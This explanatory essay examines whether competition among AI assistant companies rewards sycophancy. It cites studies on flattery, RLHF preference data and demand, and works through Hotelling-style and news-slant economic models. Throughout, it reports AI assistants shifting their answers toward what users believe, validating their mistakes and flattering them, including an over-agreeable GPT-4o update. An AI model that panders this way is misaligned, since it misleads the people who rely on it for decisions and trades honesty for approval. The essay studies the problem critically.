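# Competition over AI personalities and the risk of pandering

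## What AI companies sell when they sell a personality

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. An assistant's personality is its usual manner, including how warm or curt its replies are, how readily it agrees, and whether its answers lean politically. Companies compete on personality as well as capability. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in June 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) listed the improvements as better conversation, better advice and an easier manner. The worry is that an assistant people enjoy talking to may be one that confirms what they already believe. Economists have studied the same worry about newspapers and television for more than twenty years.

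### Tone, substance and slant

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that her city is bringing in rent control, so rents will fall, and asks whether she should wait a year before looking for a new flat. Suppose also that the best research available to the assistant suggests that rent caps mainly help tenants who stay where they are, while people looking for a flat gain little and may find fewer on offer.

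A flattering assistant congratulates her on thinking ahead and agrees that rents will fall. A neutral one explains that the cap would mostly protect sitting tenants, which she does not intend to be, and that waiting could leave her with less choice. A blunt one replies, "No. Caps help people who stay put, and you're moving. Start looking now."

The neutral and blunt answers differ a good deal in tone but hardly at all in substance. The flattering answer differs from them in both, but tone and substance can vary separately. An assistant could open with the same congratulations and then correct her, or it could confirm her mistake in the flat tone of an encyclopaedia, which is hard to spot. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study in which a user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied, in measured language, that the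 deception seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Participants could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones and found both equally neutral.

LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at MIT draw the same distinction, between "numerical" sycophancy, a shift in the answer toward the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, the reassurance around the answer. Experimenters can vary one while holding the other constant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants with identical instructions on tone, so that only the treatment of the user's views differed.

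Tone and substance also seem to affect people differently. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, including an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which validating language mostly made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mostly made attitudes more extreme. But the two are hard to separate when training a model. The same review cites a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training a model to be warm and empathetic makes it substantially more sycophantic. A company that wants to sell a warm model may therefore unintentionally make it more likely to agree with users.

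Political slant is different from sycophancy. An assistant is slanted if it selects or shades true information in a way that favours one view. Imagine two more assistants, both accurate, answering questions about rent control. One dwells on the tenants who keep their homes, the other on the landlords who take flats off the market. Each would favour the same view whether a tenant or a landlord asked, whereas a sycophantic assistant would change its answer to suit the person asking. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's own opinions and its sycophancy separately.

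A simple test for pandering is to ask the same question again with the opposite opinion. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates this with intermittent fasting. A user who hints that fasting works gets an encouraging summary of the evidence, while a user who hints that it is a fad gets a discouraging one. Both replies begin by assuring the user that she is right.

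### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what its evidence supports, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. In Cheng and Reshidi's formal definition, *t* is the distance from the user's prior (what she believes before she hears the answer) to the assistant's own best estimate, and *r*(*t*) is the distance from her prior to the answer it gives. The answer is sycophantic when |*r*(*t*)| < |*t*|. If the tenant expects rents to fall by 10 per cent and the assistant's best estimate is a rise of 2 per cent, the honest answer is 12 points from her prior. An answer of "a fall of about 4 per cent" is only 6 points away, so it is sycophantic even though it contradicts her.

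Flattery is praise and a validating tone, with or without any such shift. Neither should be confused with hallucination, which means giving answers that have no basis in fact or data. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reply can be accurate and still be sycophantic if it is oriented toward pleasing the user.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" more loosely than this. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They agreed much less on which behaviours qualify. Most counted open flattery and agreement with a user's claims, but they were split on softened criticism and a comforting tone.

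### Why honesty is an awkward thing to sell

Economists distinguish two kinds of differences between products. Horizontal differentiation concerns features over which tastes vary, so that at equal prices some buyers prefer one product and some the other. Tone is an example, since some users want encouragement and others find it cloying. In LaMontagne's article, Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, compares choosing a personality to choosing different people as friends. Vertical differentiation concerns features that everyone ranks the same way. At the same price, any programmer would prefer an assistant whose code runs to one whose code crashes.

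Buyers can only rank what they can observe, so honesty may not work as a vertical quality, one that all buyers rank the same way, even though hardly anyone would say they want a less accurate adviser. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A tenant who favours rent control may never learn what rents would have been without the cap, or whether the flat she passed over was the best she would see. If she can't observe accuracy, she has to judge the answer by how it reads and how well it fits what she already thought. A neighbour who distrusts rent control will do the same and reach the opposite ranking. To the company, their demand looks just like a difference in taste, even though the facts about the city's rents are the same for both.

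Published test results give users limited help in judging how accurately a model will answer their own questions. Cheng and Reshidi observe that a company may advertise that its model answers 96 per cent of graduate mathematics questions correctly, but that a user with a question about her taxes learns very little from this. Whether honesty behaves as quality or as taste therefore depends on the topic and on how easily users can check an answer against the truth or an independent source. The same company could plausibly face strong competition on accuracy in programming and very little in relationship advice.

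When few users check an assistant's answers, the market can settle into a pandering equilibrium, in which every company tells users what they want to hear and none would gain by becoming more honest alone. Suppose two sycophantic assistants have the same price and 50 users each. Thirty of the 100 users check answers and would switch to an honest assistant. The other seventy can't tell the difference and choose whichever assistant agrees with them. If only one company made its assistant honest, it would drop from 50 users to 30, so neither company does. The seventy might all be better off with honest assistants, but neither company would gain users by offering them one. If sixty users checked answers instead, the company that became honest would grow from 50 users to 60, and its rival would have to follow.

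### How a company sets a personality

Most of an assistant's manner comes from training. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, companies commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer in each. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the assistant toward answers that the preference model scores highly, so the assistant learns to produce what the raters like.

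In October 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the first full account of how training on human preferences rewards agreement, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had collected, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. The preference model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored a correction with a good explanation above a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake, but on the most difficult misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters without internet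 access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The problem of unobservable honesty therefore also arises in training, because raters cannot reward accuracy they have no way to see.

Three years later, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found a weaker pull toward agreement than this account had led many to expect. The paper measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between answers that usually come from different models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the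 gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to a market, since real users choose between rival products, and its voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer on questions where a friend ought to object.

Companies now use language models as well as human raters to judge responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the grading instructions matter. They trained a small model using rubrics that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played down those values.

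After training, a company can still easily change an assistant's manner through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used one underlying model for four assistants, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic, and changed only the system prompt.

Users can also adjust a model's personality. ChatGPT's base styles have included Professional, Friendly, Candid and Cynical, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which OpenAI told users do not affect the model's capabilities. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour make the same distinction. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style are defaults that can shift with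 cues in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction. The distinction is sensible, but the rules describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what a model does. They already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when, according to *SpecEval* (2025), an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

### Who pays

How much a company gains from an agreeable AI depends on who pays the company. OpenAI, which counts 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), offers Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A subscription earns money until the customer cancels, so it rewards usefulness and pleasantness without distinguishing well between them. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that relies on them gains from longer and more frequent conversations, whether or not the AI gives good advice. In principle, business contracts discourage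 flattery, because the firm that signs the contract is usually not the person being flattered and can afford to test answers before it buys. Developers who build on a company's model write their own system prompts and can make their products as agreeable as they like.

OpenAI says it aims to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. Outsiders can do little to verify this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many of the ChatGPT users whose comments it analysed saw sycophancy as a deliberate business decision, while others saw it as a by-product of training.

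### Four hypotheses about where competition leads

The most familiar fear is that all AI assistants will flatter their users. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado draws a comparison with social media and warns that as competition between laboratories intensifies, developers may feel compelled to put engagement and market share ahead of honesty. Every assistant would then drift toward agreeing with its users, and those who switched would find the same flattery elsewhere.

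A second view is that assistants will polarise, with companies adopting opposing political slants, as some newspapers have, and users choosing assistants that match their politics. This could happen without sycophancy in the strict sense, because an assistant with a fixed slant doesn't have to adjust to its users if only like-minded people choose it.

A third possibility is niche capture, in which a firm serves the tastes of a small group so closely that its members rarely leave or hear other views. This might happen at the edges of a general market that stays reasonably honest, or a large company might do it within one product by giving each user a different version.

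The rival hypothesis is that competition rewards honesty. In its simplest form, users catch bad advice and leave, as the sixty checkers did in the example above. A less obvious form does not require any company to be honest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) describes a doctor who consults AI models supplied by competing drug companies. Each company wants to push its own drug, but one company's gain is another's loss, so the biases cancel and the companies' interests average out to the doctor's own. The paper shows that under conditions like these, a user can do as well with several differently misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model.

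The hopeful result depends on assistants being biased in different ways. Opposed political slants might cancel for a user who consults both sides. Shared flattery would not, because every assistant would lean toward what the user already thinks, and a second opinion would only make her more confident. The result is therefore most useful against polarisation and least useful against pandering, the outcome people fear most.

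### What evidence would tell them apart

Widespread sycophancy among AI models is weak evidence that competition causes it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Companies competing to flatter users could produce this result, but an unintended flaw in training methods they all share would explain it equally well. In that case, a monopolist using the same methods might well sell a sycophantic model too. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun, so earlier stages of training probably contribute.

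Reversing the user's stated opinion is a better way to distinguish common flattery from polarisation. Under common flattery, every assistant's answer changes with the user's opinion, while under polarisation each assistant keeps its answer and the answers differ between assistants. The signs of niche capture would be strong agreement with users in small or heavily personalised products, and users who seldom leave or use anything else.

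*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examines three parts of the market's influence: whether newer models are more sycophantic than older ones (supply), whether users want more sycophancy than they now get (demand), and whether people turn to AI most in the decisions where it misleads them (selection). It found no sign of any of the three. This is evidence against a race toward ever more flattery, but it does not rule out a pandering equilibrium. A market that had already settled into one would show no upward trend either, and the paper suggests that existing models may be close to the level of validation users like best. Much also depends on how many users are naive, meaning that they underestimate how sycophantic an assistant is or fail to notice the harm, because users who expect flattery can discount it.

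Any of these comparisons can go wrong in the measurement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found clear differences in how far ten models validated users in personal and workplace conflicts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro among the highest. Yet Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one earlier benchmark and the least on another, because the first measured whether models gave in on factual questions and the second measured social validation. A company could improve its score on one test by cutting compliments without changing the substance of its answers.

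The most informative evidence would come from changes in how assistants behave and in how easily users can check their answers. If a company made its assistant less agreeable and users left for a more flattering rival, that would suggest that competition rewards pandering. If users stayed, or new ones arrived from elsewhere, that would considerably strengthen the hypothesis that competition rewards honesty. If sycophancy fell on topics where answers had become easier to check but persisted on other topics, the pattern would be hard to explain by training alone.

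## Two assistants competing on a line: a worked model

Competition on personality can make assistants more alike or less alike, depending largely on whether the companies also compete on price. Economists study this with a spatial model, which places products and users on a line. The farther a product is from a user's taste, the less it suits her. Here the line runs from 0, the bluntest manner anyone wants in an assistant, to 1, the warmest. Users are spread evenly along it, each at the manner she likes best, and each picks exactly one assistant.

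A user at *x* who picks an assistant at *y* loses *t*(*x* − *y*)² a month, where *t* sets how much she minds a poor fit. If *t* is $12, a user at one end loses $12 a month with an assistant at the other end, $3 with one in the middle and 75 cents with one a quarter of the way along. Because the distance is squared, small mismatches cost her little and large ones cost much more. The line represents only taste, so no point on it is more honest than another. Flattery can do harm, so the model needs a separate term for it. Economists who model newspaper slant use the same kind of line, with politics in place of warmth.

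### Free assistants meet in the middle

Suppose two assistants, A and B, are free and each company earns the same amount from every user, for instance by showing advertisements, so only the number of users matters. Each user picks the nearer assistant. If A starts at 0.3 and B at 0.8, the boundary between them is halfway, at 0.55, so A has 55 per cent of users and B has 45. B can do better by moving to 0.31, just on the warm side of A, where it would have almost 70 per cent. A then has a reason to move to the warm side of B, and the moves stop only when both are at 0.5. Each has half the users there, and a company that moved to 0.6 would drop to 45 per cent.

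Economists call this outcome minimum differentiation and trace it to Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). His main example was slightly different. Two shops on a street set prices as well as locations, and customers' transport costs rose in proportion to distance. But he applied the idea widely, including to cases without prices. He thought the Republican and Democratic parties drew together because a party that moved toward its rival kept the voters at its own extreme and gained some in between. He also replaced distance with taste, using the example of two cider merchants, one selling a sweeter cider than the other, and concluded that "Buyers are confronted everywhere with an excessive sameness."

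With both assistants at 0.5, the average user loses $1 a month to poor fit. If one were at 0.25 and the other at 0.75, she would lose 25 cents, and each company would still have half the users. But neither company would keep its assistant there, because it could gain users by moving it closer to 0.5.

The argument assumes that users at the ends will accept a middling manner because they have nowhere else to go. Hotelling saw that the pull toward the centre weakens when distant customers buy less. If nobody will use an assistant more than 0.25 away from their taste, two assistants in the middle would share the users between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a quarter of the market. At 0.25 and 0.75, they would have half each. Those positions are also the best ones for users, so the companies' interests and the users' would align in this case.

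### Prices push them apart

Now let the companies charge a monthly price, and assume that serving a user costs nothing. They choose positions first and prices afterwards. With A at *y*₁ charging *p*₁ and B at *y*₂ charging *p*₂, the boundary lies at the user for whom price plus poor fit comes to the same total either way:

*p*₁ + *t*(*x* − *y*₁)² = *p*₂ + *t*(*x* − *y*₂)²

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / [2*t*(*y*₂ − *y*₁)]

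Everyone below *x* picks A. The first term is the midpoint between the assistants, as before. The second is how far a price difference shifts the boundary. It grows as the assistants get closer together, because users then have less reason to pay extra for one of them.

A is at 0 and B is at 1. A's share is then 1/2 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/2*t*, and its profit is that share times *p*₁. A higher price brings in more from each remaining user but drives some away, and A's profit is highest at *p*₁ = (*t* + *p*₂)/2. B faces the same calculation, so both charge *t*, or *t* above cost if serving a user costs something. With *t* = $12, each charges $12 and has half the users, so each earns $6 a month for every user in the whole market.

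Moving nearer the middle lowers A's profit in this example. Suppose A moves to 0.25 while B stays at 1. The same steps now give prices of $9.75 for A and $8.25 for B. A's share rises to 54 per cent, but its profit falls from $6 to $5.28 because the extra users do not make up for the lower price. If A moved all the way to B's position, users would pick the cheaper assistant, and both prices would fall to cost.

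The same holds for any pair of positions. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that with quadratic loss, each firm always gains by moving away from the other. The two therefore end up at opposite ends of the line, an outcome called maximum differentiation, which is the reverse of what Hotelling had concluded.

They also found a mistake in his original argument. When loss is proportional to distance and two sellers stand close together, a small price cut can win all of a rival's customers, including those on the far side of the rival's shop. Each seller then keeps wanting to undercut the other, so no pair of prices is stable. For sellers placed symmetrically, stable prices exist only if each is within a quarter of the line's length from its own end. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*,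 likewise report stable prices for only a limited set of location pairs. Because the choice of loss curve matters, a prediction of sameness or difference that rests on one curve deserves some caution.

Maximum differentiation fits users no better on average than minimum differentiation does. With assistants at the two ends of the line, the average loss from poor fit is again $1 a month, four times what it would be at 0.25 and 0.75. The poorly served users are now those with moderate tastes, who get an assistant that is too blunt or too warm and also pay $12.

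A company that offers one personality on both free and paid plans faces both pressures. The free plan gives it a reason to make the personality acceptable to nearly everyone, and the paid plan gives it a reason to make the personality different enough that subscribers won't leave over a few dollars. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on which plan earns the company more money.

Assistants also differ on more than one feature. Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996), in *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, extended the model to products with two or three features and found that two price-setting firms differ as much as possible on one feature and as little as possible on the others. If this carries over to assistants, two companies could offer products with opposite political slants but nearly identical warmth. An observer who looked only at politics might well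 overestimate how much choice users had.

### Three or more companies

Hotelling expected later sellers to keep clustering, but Eaton and Lipsey (1972) found in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* that minimum differentiation, the meeting in the middle, occurs only when there are just two firms.

With three free assistants, the positions never settle. If all three are at 0.5, each has a third of the users, and one that moves slightly to the side gets almost half. If they spread out, the outer two gain by moving inward, until the middle one has so few users that it moves to the outside. According to Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament (2026), in *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy*, the fixed-price game has no equilibrium in definite positions with three firms, exactly one with two, four or five, and infinitely many with more than five. With four firms, the equilibrium has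 two at 0.25 and two at 0.75. Even spacing would be best for users, but it is not an equilibrium, because the outermost firms gain by moving in. Babel, Milionis and Xue (2026) note in *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* that three firms that choose their positions at random still spread out on average.

A market with several large free assistants should therefore have more than one style of personality, though the assistants probably cluster around a few styles. If they are all ingratiating in the same ways, competition for the middle of a line of tastes is an unlikely explanation.

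When companies charge, another rival mainly lowers prices. If A and B stay at the ends and a third assistant enters at 0.5, the best price for each is *t*/4, so the price falls from $12 to $3. This is because the nearest rival is half as far away, and the price a firm can sustain is proportional to the square of that distance. The new positions may not last, since the outer firms might want to move. In Feldin (2012), *Three Firms on a Unit Disk Market*, three price-setting firms whose products have two features differ to an intermediate degree on both, whereas two firms would differ completely on one.

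### When one assistant is better

So far the two assistants have been equally good. Suppose now that A is back at 0 and B at 1, but A writes more reliable code, an advantage that every user values at $6 a month. A's share becomes 1/2 + (6 + *p*₂ − *p*₁)/24. When each company picks its best price given the other's, A charges $14 and B charges $10. A's price is $2 higher than when the assistants were equally good, a third of the value of its advantage, and B's is $2 lower. A's share is 58 per cent and B's is 42 per cent, with profits of about $8.17 and $4.17.

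B keeps two users in five even though it is worse on a feature that everyone ranks the same way, because some people prefer its personality and others its lower price. A's lead on that feature would have to be worth $36, three times *t*, before B lost its last user. A pleasant personality can therefore help a weaker product keep users for a long time.

Distance protects B less when assistants are free, because B can't compensate with a discount. A $6 lead would give A 75 per cent of users if the two were at opposite ends, and all of them if they were side by side. A weaker free assistant therefore has a reason to stay away from the better one, and the better one has a reason to move toward it, so the two no longer settle in the middle.

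In this model, honesty has the same effect as reliable code, but only to the extent that users notice it. If they perceive half of a $6 advantage, the honest company charges $13 and takes 54 per cent of the market, while its rival charges $11 and takes 46 per cent. If they perceive none of it, the honest company sells as though it had no advantage and still bears whatever the honesty cost it.

### Adding flattery

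The next step is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Let *f* be the amount of flattery in an assistant, in substance as well as tone, so that a high *f* includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. Users enjoy it, by *af* dollars a month, and it harms them through bad decisions, by *kf*²/2. The harm starts small and grows faster than the pleasure. A user notices only a share λ of the harm, so she perceives the flattery as worth

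*af* − λ*kf*²/2

while its true value to her is *af* − *kf*²/2. A careful user has λ = 1. A naive user has a smaller λ.

Companies care about perceived value because, as in the quality example, a lead that users perceive raises a company's price and share whatever its rival does. Each company therefore adds flattery until the harm users notice from a little more equals the pleasure it gives them. This happens when *a* = λ*kf*, or *f* = *a*/(λ*k*).

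In this example, *a* = 4 and *k* = 2. Both companies choose *f* = 2 if all users are careful and *f* = 8 if all users have λ = 1/4. The table shows what each kind of user thinks the two levels are worth.

| Value per month | *f* = 2 | *f* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful user (λ = 1), also the true value | $4 | −$32 |
| Naive user (λ = 1/4) | $7 | $16 |

At *f* = 8, the naive user believes she gains $16 a month from the flattery but loses $32. A user who notices only a quarter of the harm gets four times as much flattery as one who notices all of it, and the damage grows by a much larger factor.

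The level of flattery, *f* = *a*/(λ*k*), doesn't depend on the number of companies or on *t*. When a third assistant enters at 0.5, the price falls from $12 to $3, but all three companies still choose *f* = 8. Users save $9 on the subscription but still lose $32 to flattery. A monopolist would also choose *f* = 8, because it too can charge more for an assistant that users think is better, so on these assumptions competition neither causes nor removes the flattery.

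Competition could still reduce flattery by raising λ. A user who sees two answers side by side may notice that one is too kind, and a company may pay to publicise a rival's failures. The illustration omits these effects because it fixes λ in advance. It is also unrealistic near λ = 0, where the predicted flattery grows without limit, since real users would presumably tire of it at some point.

If one company turns honest while all users are naive, its *f* = 2 looks $9 worse to them than its rival's *f* = 8. With the two at opposite ends of the line, the honest company's price falls to $9, its share to 37.5 per cent and its profit from $6 to about $3.38. The flattering company raises its price to $15 and earns more. Neither company will turn honest alone, so the situation in which both flatter is a pandering equilibrium. The honest company still keeps some users because they like its manner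 enough to accept what they take to be a worse product. If both assistants were free, it would keep one user in eight.

### When careful users can support an honest company

Real markets contain both kinds of user. Naive users prefer *f* = 8 by $9 a month, while careful users prefer *f* = 2 by $36 a month. Because the careful users' preference is four times as strong, an honest company may be able to stay in business by serving them even when they are a minority.

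Suppose A is honest, B flatters, and they sit at opposite ends of the line. The worst possible fit costs a user $12, so even a careful user who would love B's manner will pay up to $24 more for A. A could therefore charge $24 and keep every careful user even if B were free. Averaged over all users in the market, A's profit per user is at least $24 times the careful share. If a quarter of users are careful, that is $6, the same as A earned when both companies flattered. If more than a quarter are careful, a company gains by becoming the only honest one. The true threshold may be lower, since B can charge naive users and so has little reason to give its product away.

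A needs fewer careful users than that to stay in business. If its fixed costs are $1.20 a month per user in the whole market, it needs only 5 per cent of users to be careful.

If the assistants are free, A needs many more careful users. It would attract all of them and one in eight of the naive users, so to keep half the market it needs about 43 per cent of users to be careful. If the two assistants were identical in manner, it would need 50 per cent, as in the earlier example of 100 users who could switch but not pay extra. An assistant funded by advertising earns the same from each user, however much she minds being misled, whereas charging a price lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones.

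Three things could spoil this for the honest company. Careful users have to be able to tell which assistant is honest before they subscribe, and on many questions they can't. A flattering company could compete for the careful users directly by launching an honest version, or even by giving each user her own version. And the same person may be careful about her code but naive about her marriage. Even if the honest assistant survives, it doesn't protect the naive users, who stay with the flattering one.

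### What demand data show

The model assumes that users have different tastes, care somewhat about price and each pick one assistant. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) offers early evidence on these assumptions from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' large language models. The data run from January to April 2025, so the models are long out of date, but the buyers' behaviour is still informative.

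Fradkin found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek and a Llama model showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly with no visible drop in use of the models he compared it with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies meter use) against Gemini's $1.25, and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark against Gemini's 72.9. On the model's line, the two versions of Claude were close together and their rivals some distance away. But Fradkin notes that branding, or coding tools built around one model, could produce the same loyalty.

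He also found substantial multihoming, meaning the use of several competing models at once. Two coding apps and two chat apps each used a mix of models. This counts against the assumption that everyone picks one assistant, although an app's total would look just as mixed if each of its users used only one model.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced that preliminary study in December 2025 and added firm-level data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month had grown from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Yet most of those firms put over 90 per cent of their use on a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimenting. Assuming that each firm picks one model is therefore a fair approximation for most firms. However, Azure sold mainly OpenAI's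 models in this period, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would have looked more loyal to one model than it was.

In the longer data, Claude 4 Sonnet, like its predecessor, still drew its use mainly from the previous Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues also found that open models, which any provider may host, were nearly 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's use in December 2025. Users evidently care about something besides price and test scores. The paper also estimated that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 1.1 per cent, but this compares providers that host the same open model, so it doesn't reflect differences in personality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, also treats the weak response to price as evidence that models are not yet a commodity.

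Other users are more at risk of being flattered than developers are. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that the data exclude companies' own consumer products. If even these buyers stay with one family of models, people who chat with an assistant every evening may well be less likely to switch.

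The newest estimates use data closer to ordinary conversation. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, cast in mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. It estimates how much users value each feature of an answer and how much their tastes differ. For 53 per cent of simulated users, the best of ten models was not the one that suited the average user best. This is good support for horizontal differentiation, but little of the variation in taste seems to concern warmth. Tastes differed widely over emoji, tables and links. The average user liked tables, for example, but 42 per cent of users preferred an answer without one. A positive tone made almost no difference to the average vote, and the estimated spread in taste for it was close to zero.

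A line from blunt to warm may therefore be the wrong one to model, or at least a short one. The estimated spread for tone is imprecise, so moderate differences remain possible. People who are indifferent to tone may still care about agreement, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on the same site favoured it.

Accuracy affected votes more than anything else, but mainly when answers were bad. A language model scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. With other features equal, the average user chose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 about 73 per cent of the time, but chose one scoring 10 over one scoring 7 only 57 per cent of the time. A noticeably longer answer won 60 per cent of the time. We would expect these results if users catch gross errors but miss subtle ones, and flattering answers seldom contain gross errors.

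Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16 per cent of users give accuracy no weight. These users can't safely be equated with the naive users of the illustration, because the estimate assumes that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10 per cent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well. We also can't tell from votes whether a user doesn't care about an error or doesn't notice it, and only a user who doesn't notice it would change her mind if checking became easier.

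The paper's remarks on competition fit the free version of the model. It warns that if users stay with a single provider, the industry may concentrate on the AI model with the highest average appeal and neglect less common tastes. It also says that where most consumers use free services funded by advertising, companies will weigh their costs against engagement. Arena's voters pay nothing either, so the estimates give no dollar value for *t*. λ would have to measure harm that shows up later, such as a flat not rented or a quarrel made worse, but people vote soon after reading an answer, so their votes provide little evidence of it.

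## The 2005 model of a market for news, applied to assistants

In the flattery illustration, every user had the same appetite for flattery, whatever she believed. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who like news that agrees with their beliefs and newspapers that can slant the facts to supply it. In this model, competition lowers prices but does not by itself make newspapers more accurate. Accuracy depends more on whether readers share a belief or disagree.

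The paper's example of shading is an official release showing that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. Two newspapers report it differently without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one and quotes an alarmed economist. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 points without giving the level, and quotes a cheerful strategist.

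### The slant a reader likes best

Suppose a newspaper receives data *d* on whether a city's rent cap is working, where a positive number is good news for the cap. It adds a slant *s* and prints the report *n* = *d* + *s*. A reader who believes *b* and pays a price *P* gets

ū − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

ū is what the news is worth to her before any deductions. χ measures how much she dislikes slant, which takes effort to see through, and φ measures how much she dislikes news that conflicts with her belief. A rational reader, in the paper's sense, has φ = 0 and wants only information. Mullainathan and Shleifer add that χ could just as well be a cost to the newspaper, such as damage to its reputation. The model only needs slanting to cost somebody something.

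For given data, a little more slant toward her belief raises the first penalty at the rate 2χ*s* and lowers the second at the rate 2φ(*b* − *d* − *s*). She likes the slant at which the two rates are equal:

*s* = φ(*b* − *d*)/(χ + φ)

The report she likes best therefore lies a fixed fraction of the way from the data to her belief. With χ = φ = 1, that fraction is a half. If the data are 0.4, a reader who believes 1 prefers a report of 0.7, and one who believes −1 prefers −0.3. If χ were nine times φ, the fraction would be a tenth.

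Even a reader with no leaning (*b* = 0) gets some slant. Her favourite report is half of *d*, so a newspaper that caters to her understates every surprise by half. According to the paper, this is because she too dislikes having to change her mind.

A newspaper with many readers has to choose one belief to slant toward, its target *B*. It announces the target and then sets a price, and readers subscribe knowing its general character but not the next day's data. Mullainathan and Shleifer measure bias by the average of *s*². If the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and χ = φ = 1, the bias is (*B*² + 1)/4. A reader whose belief *b* differs from the target loses a further (*B* − *b*)²/2, the same kind of squared distance as on the line from blunt to warm.

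### One newspaper or two

In the examples below, ū is 6, which is high enough that everyone buys a newspaper in every case, and printing costs nothing.

If readers are rational, a monopolist prints the data without slant and charges 6. Two competing newspapers also print without slant, and because their products are identical, the price falls to zero.

Suppose instead that every reader believes 1. A monopolist can charge readers the full value of the newspaper to them, so it chooses the target they like best, which is 1. The average squared slant is 0.5 and the price is 5. When a second newspaper enters, it chooses the same target, since readers would all prefer its rival if it chose any other. The price falls to zero and the slant stays at 0.5. Adding more newspapers changes neither.

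This is a pandering equilibrium. The slanted newspapers are worth 5 to these readers and are already free, while an honest one would be worth 4, so it could win readers only by paying them.

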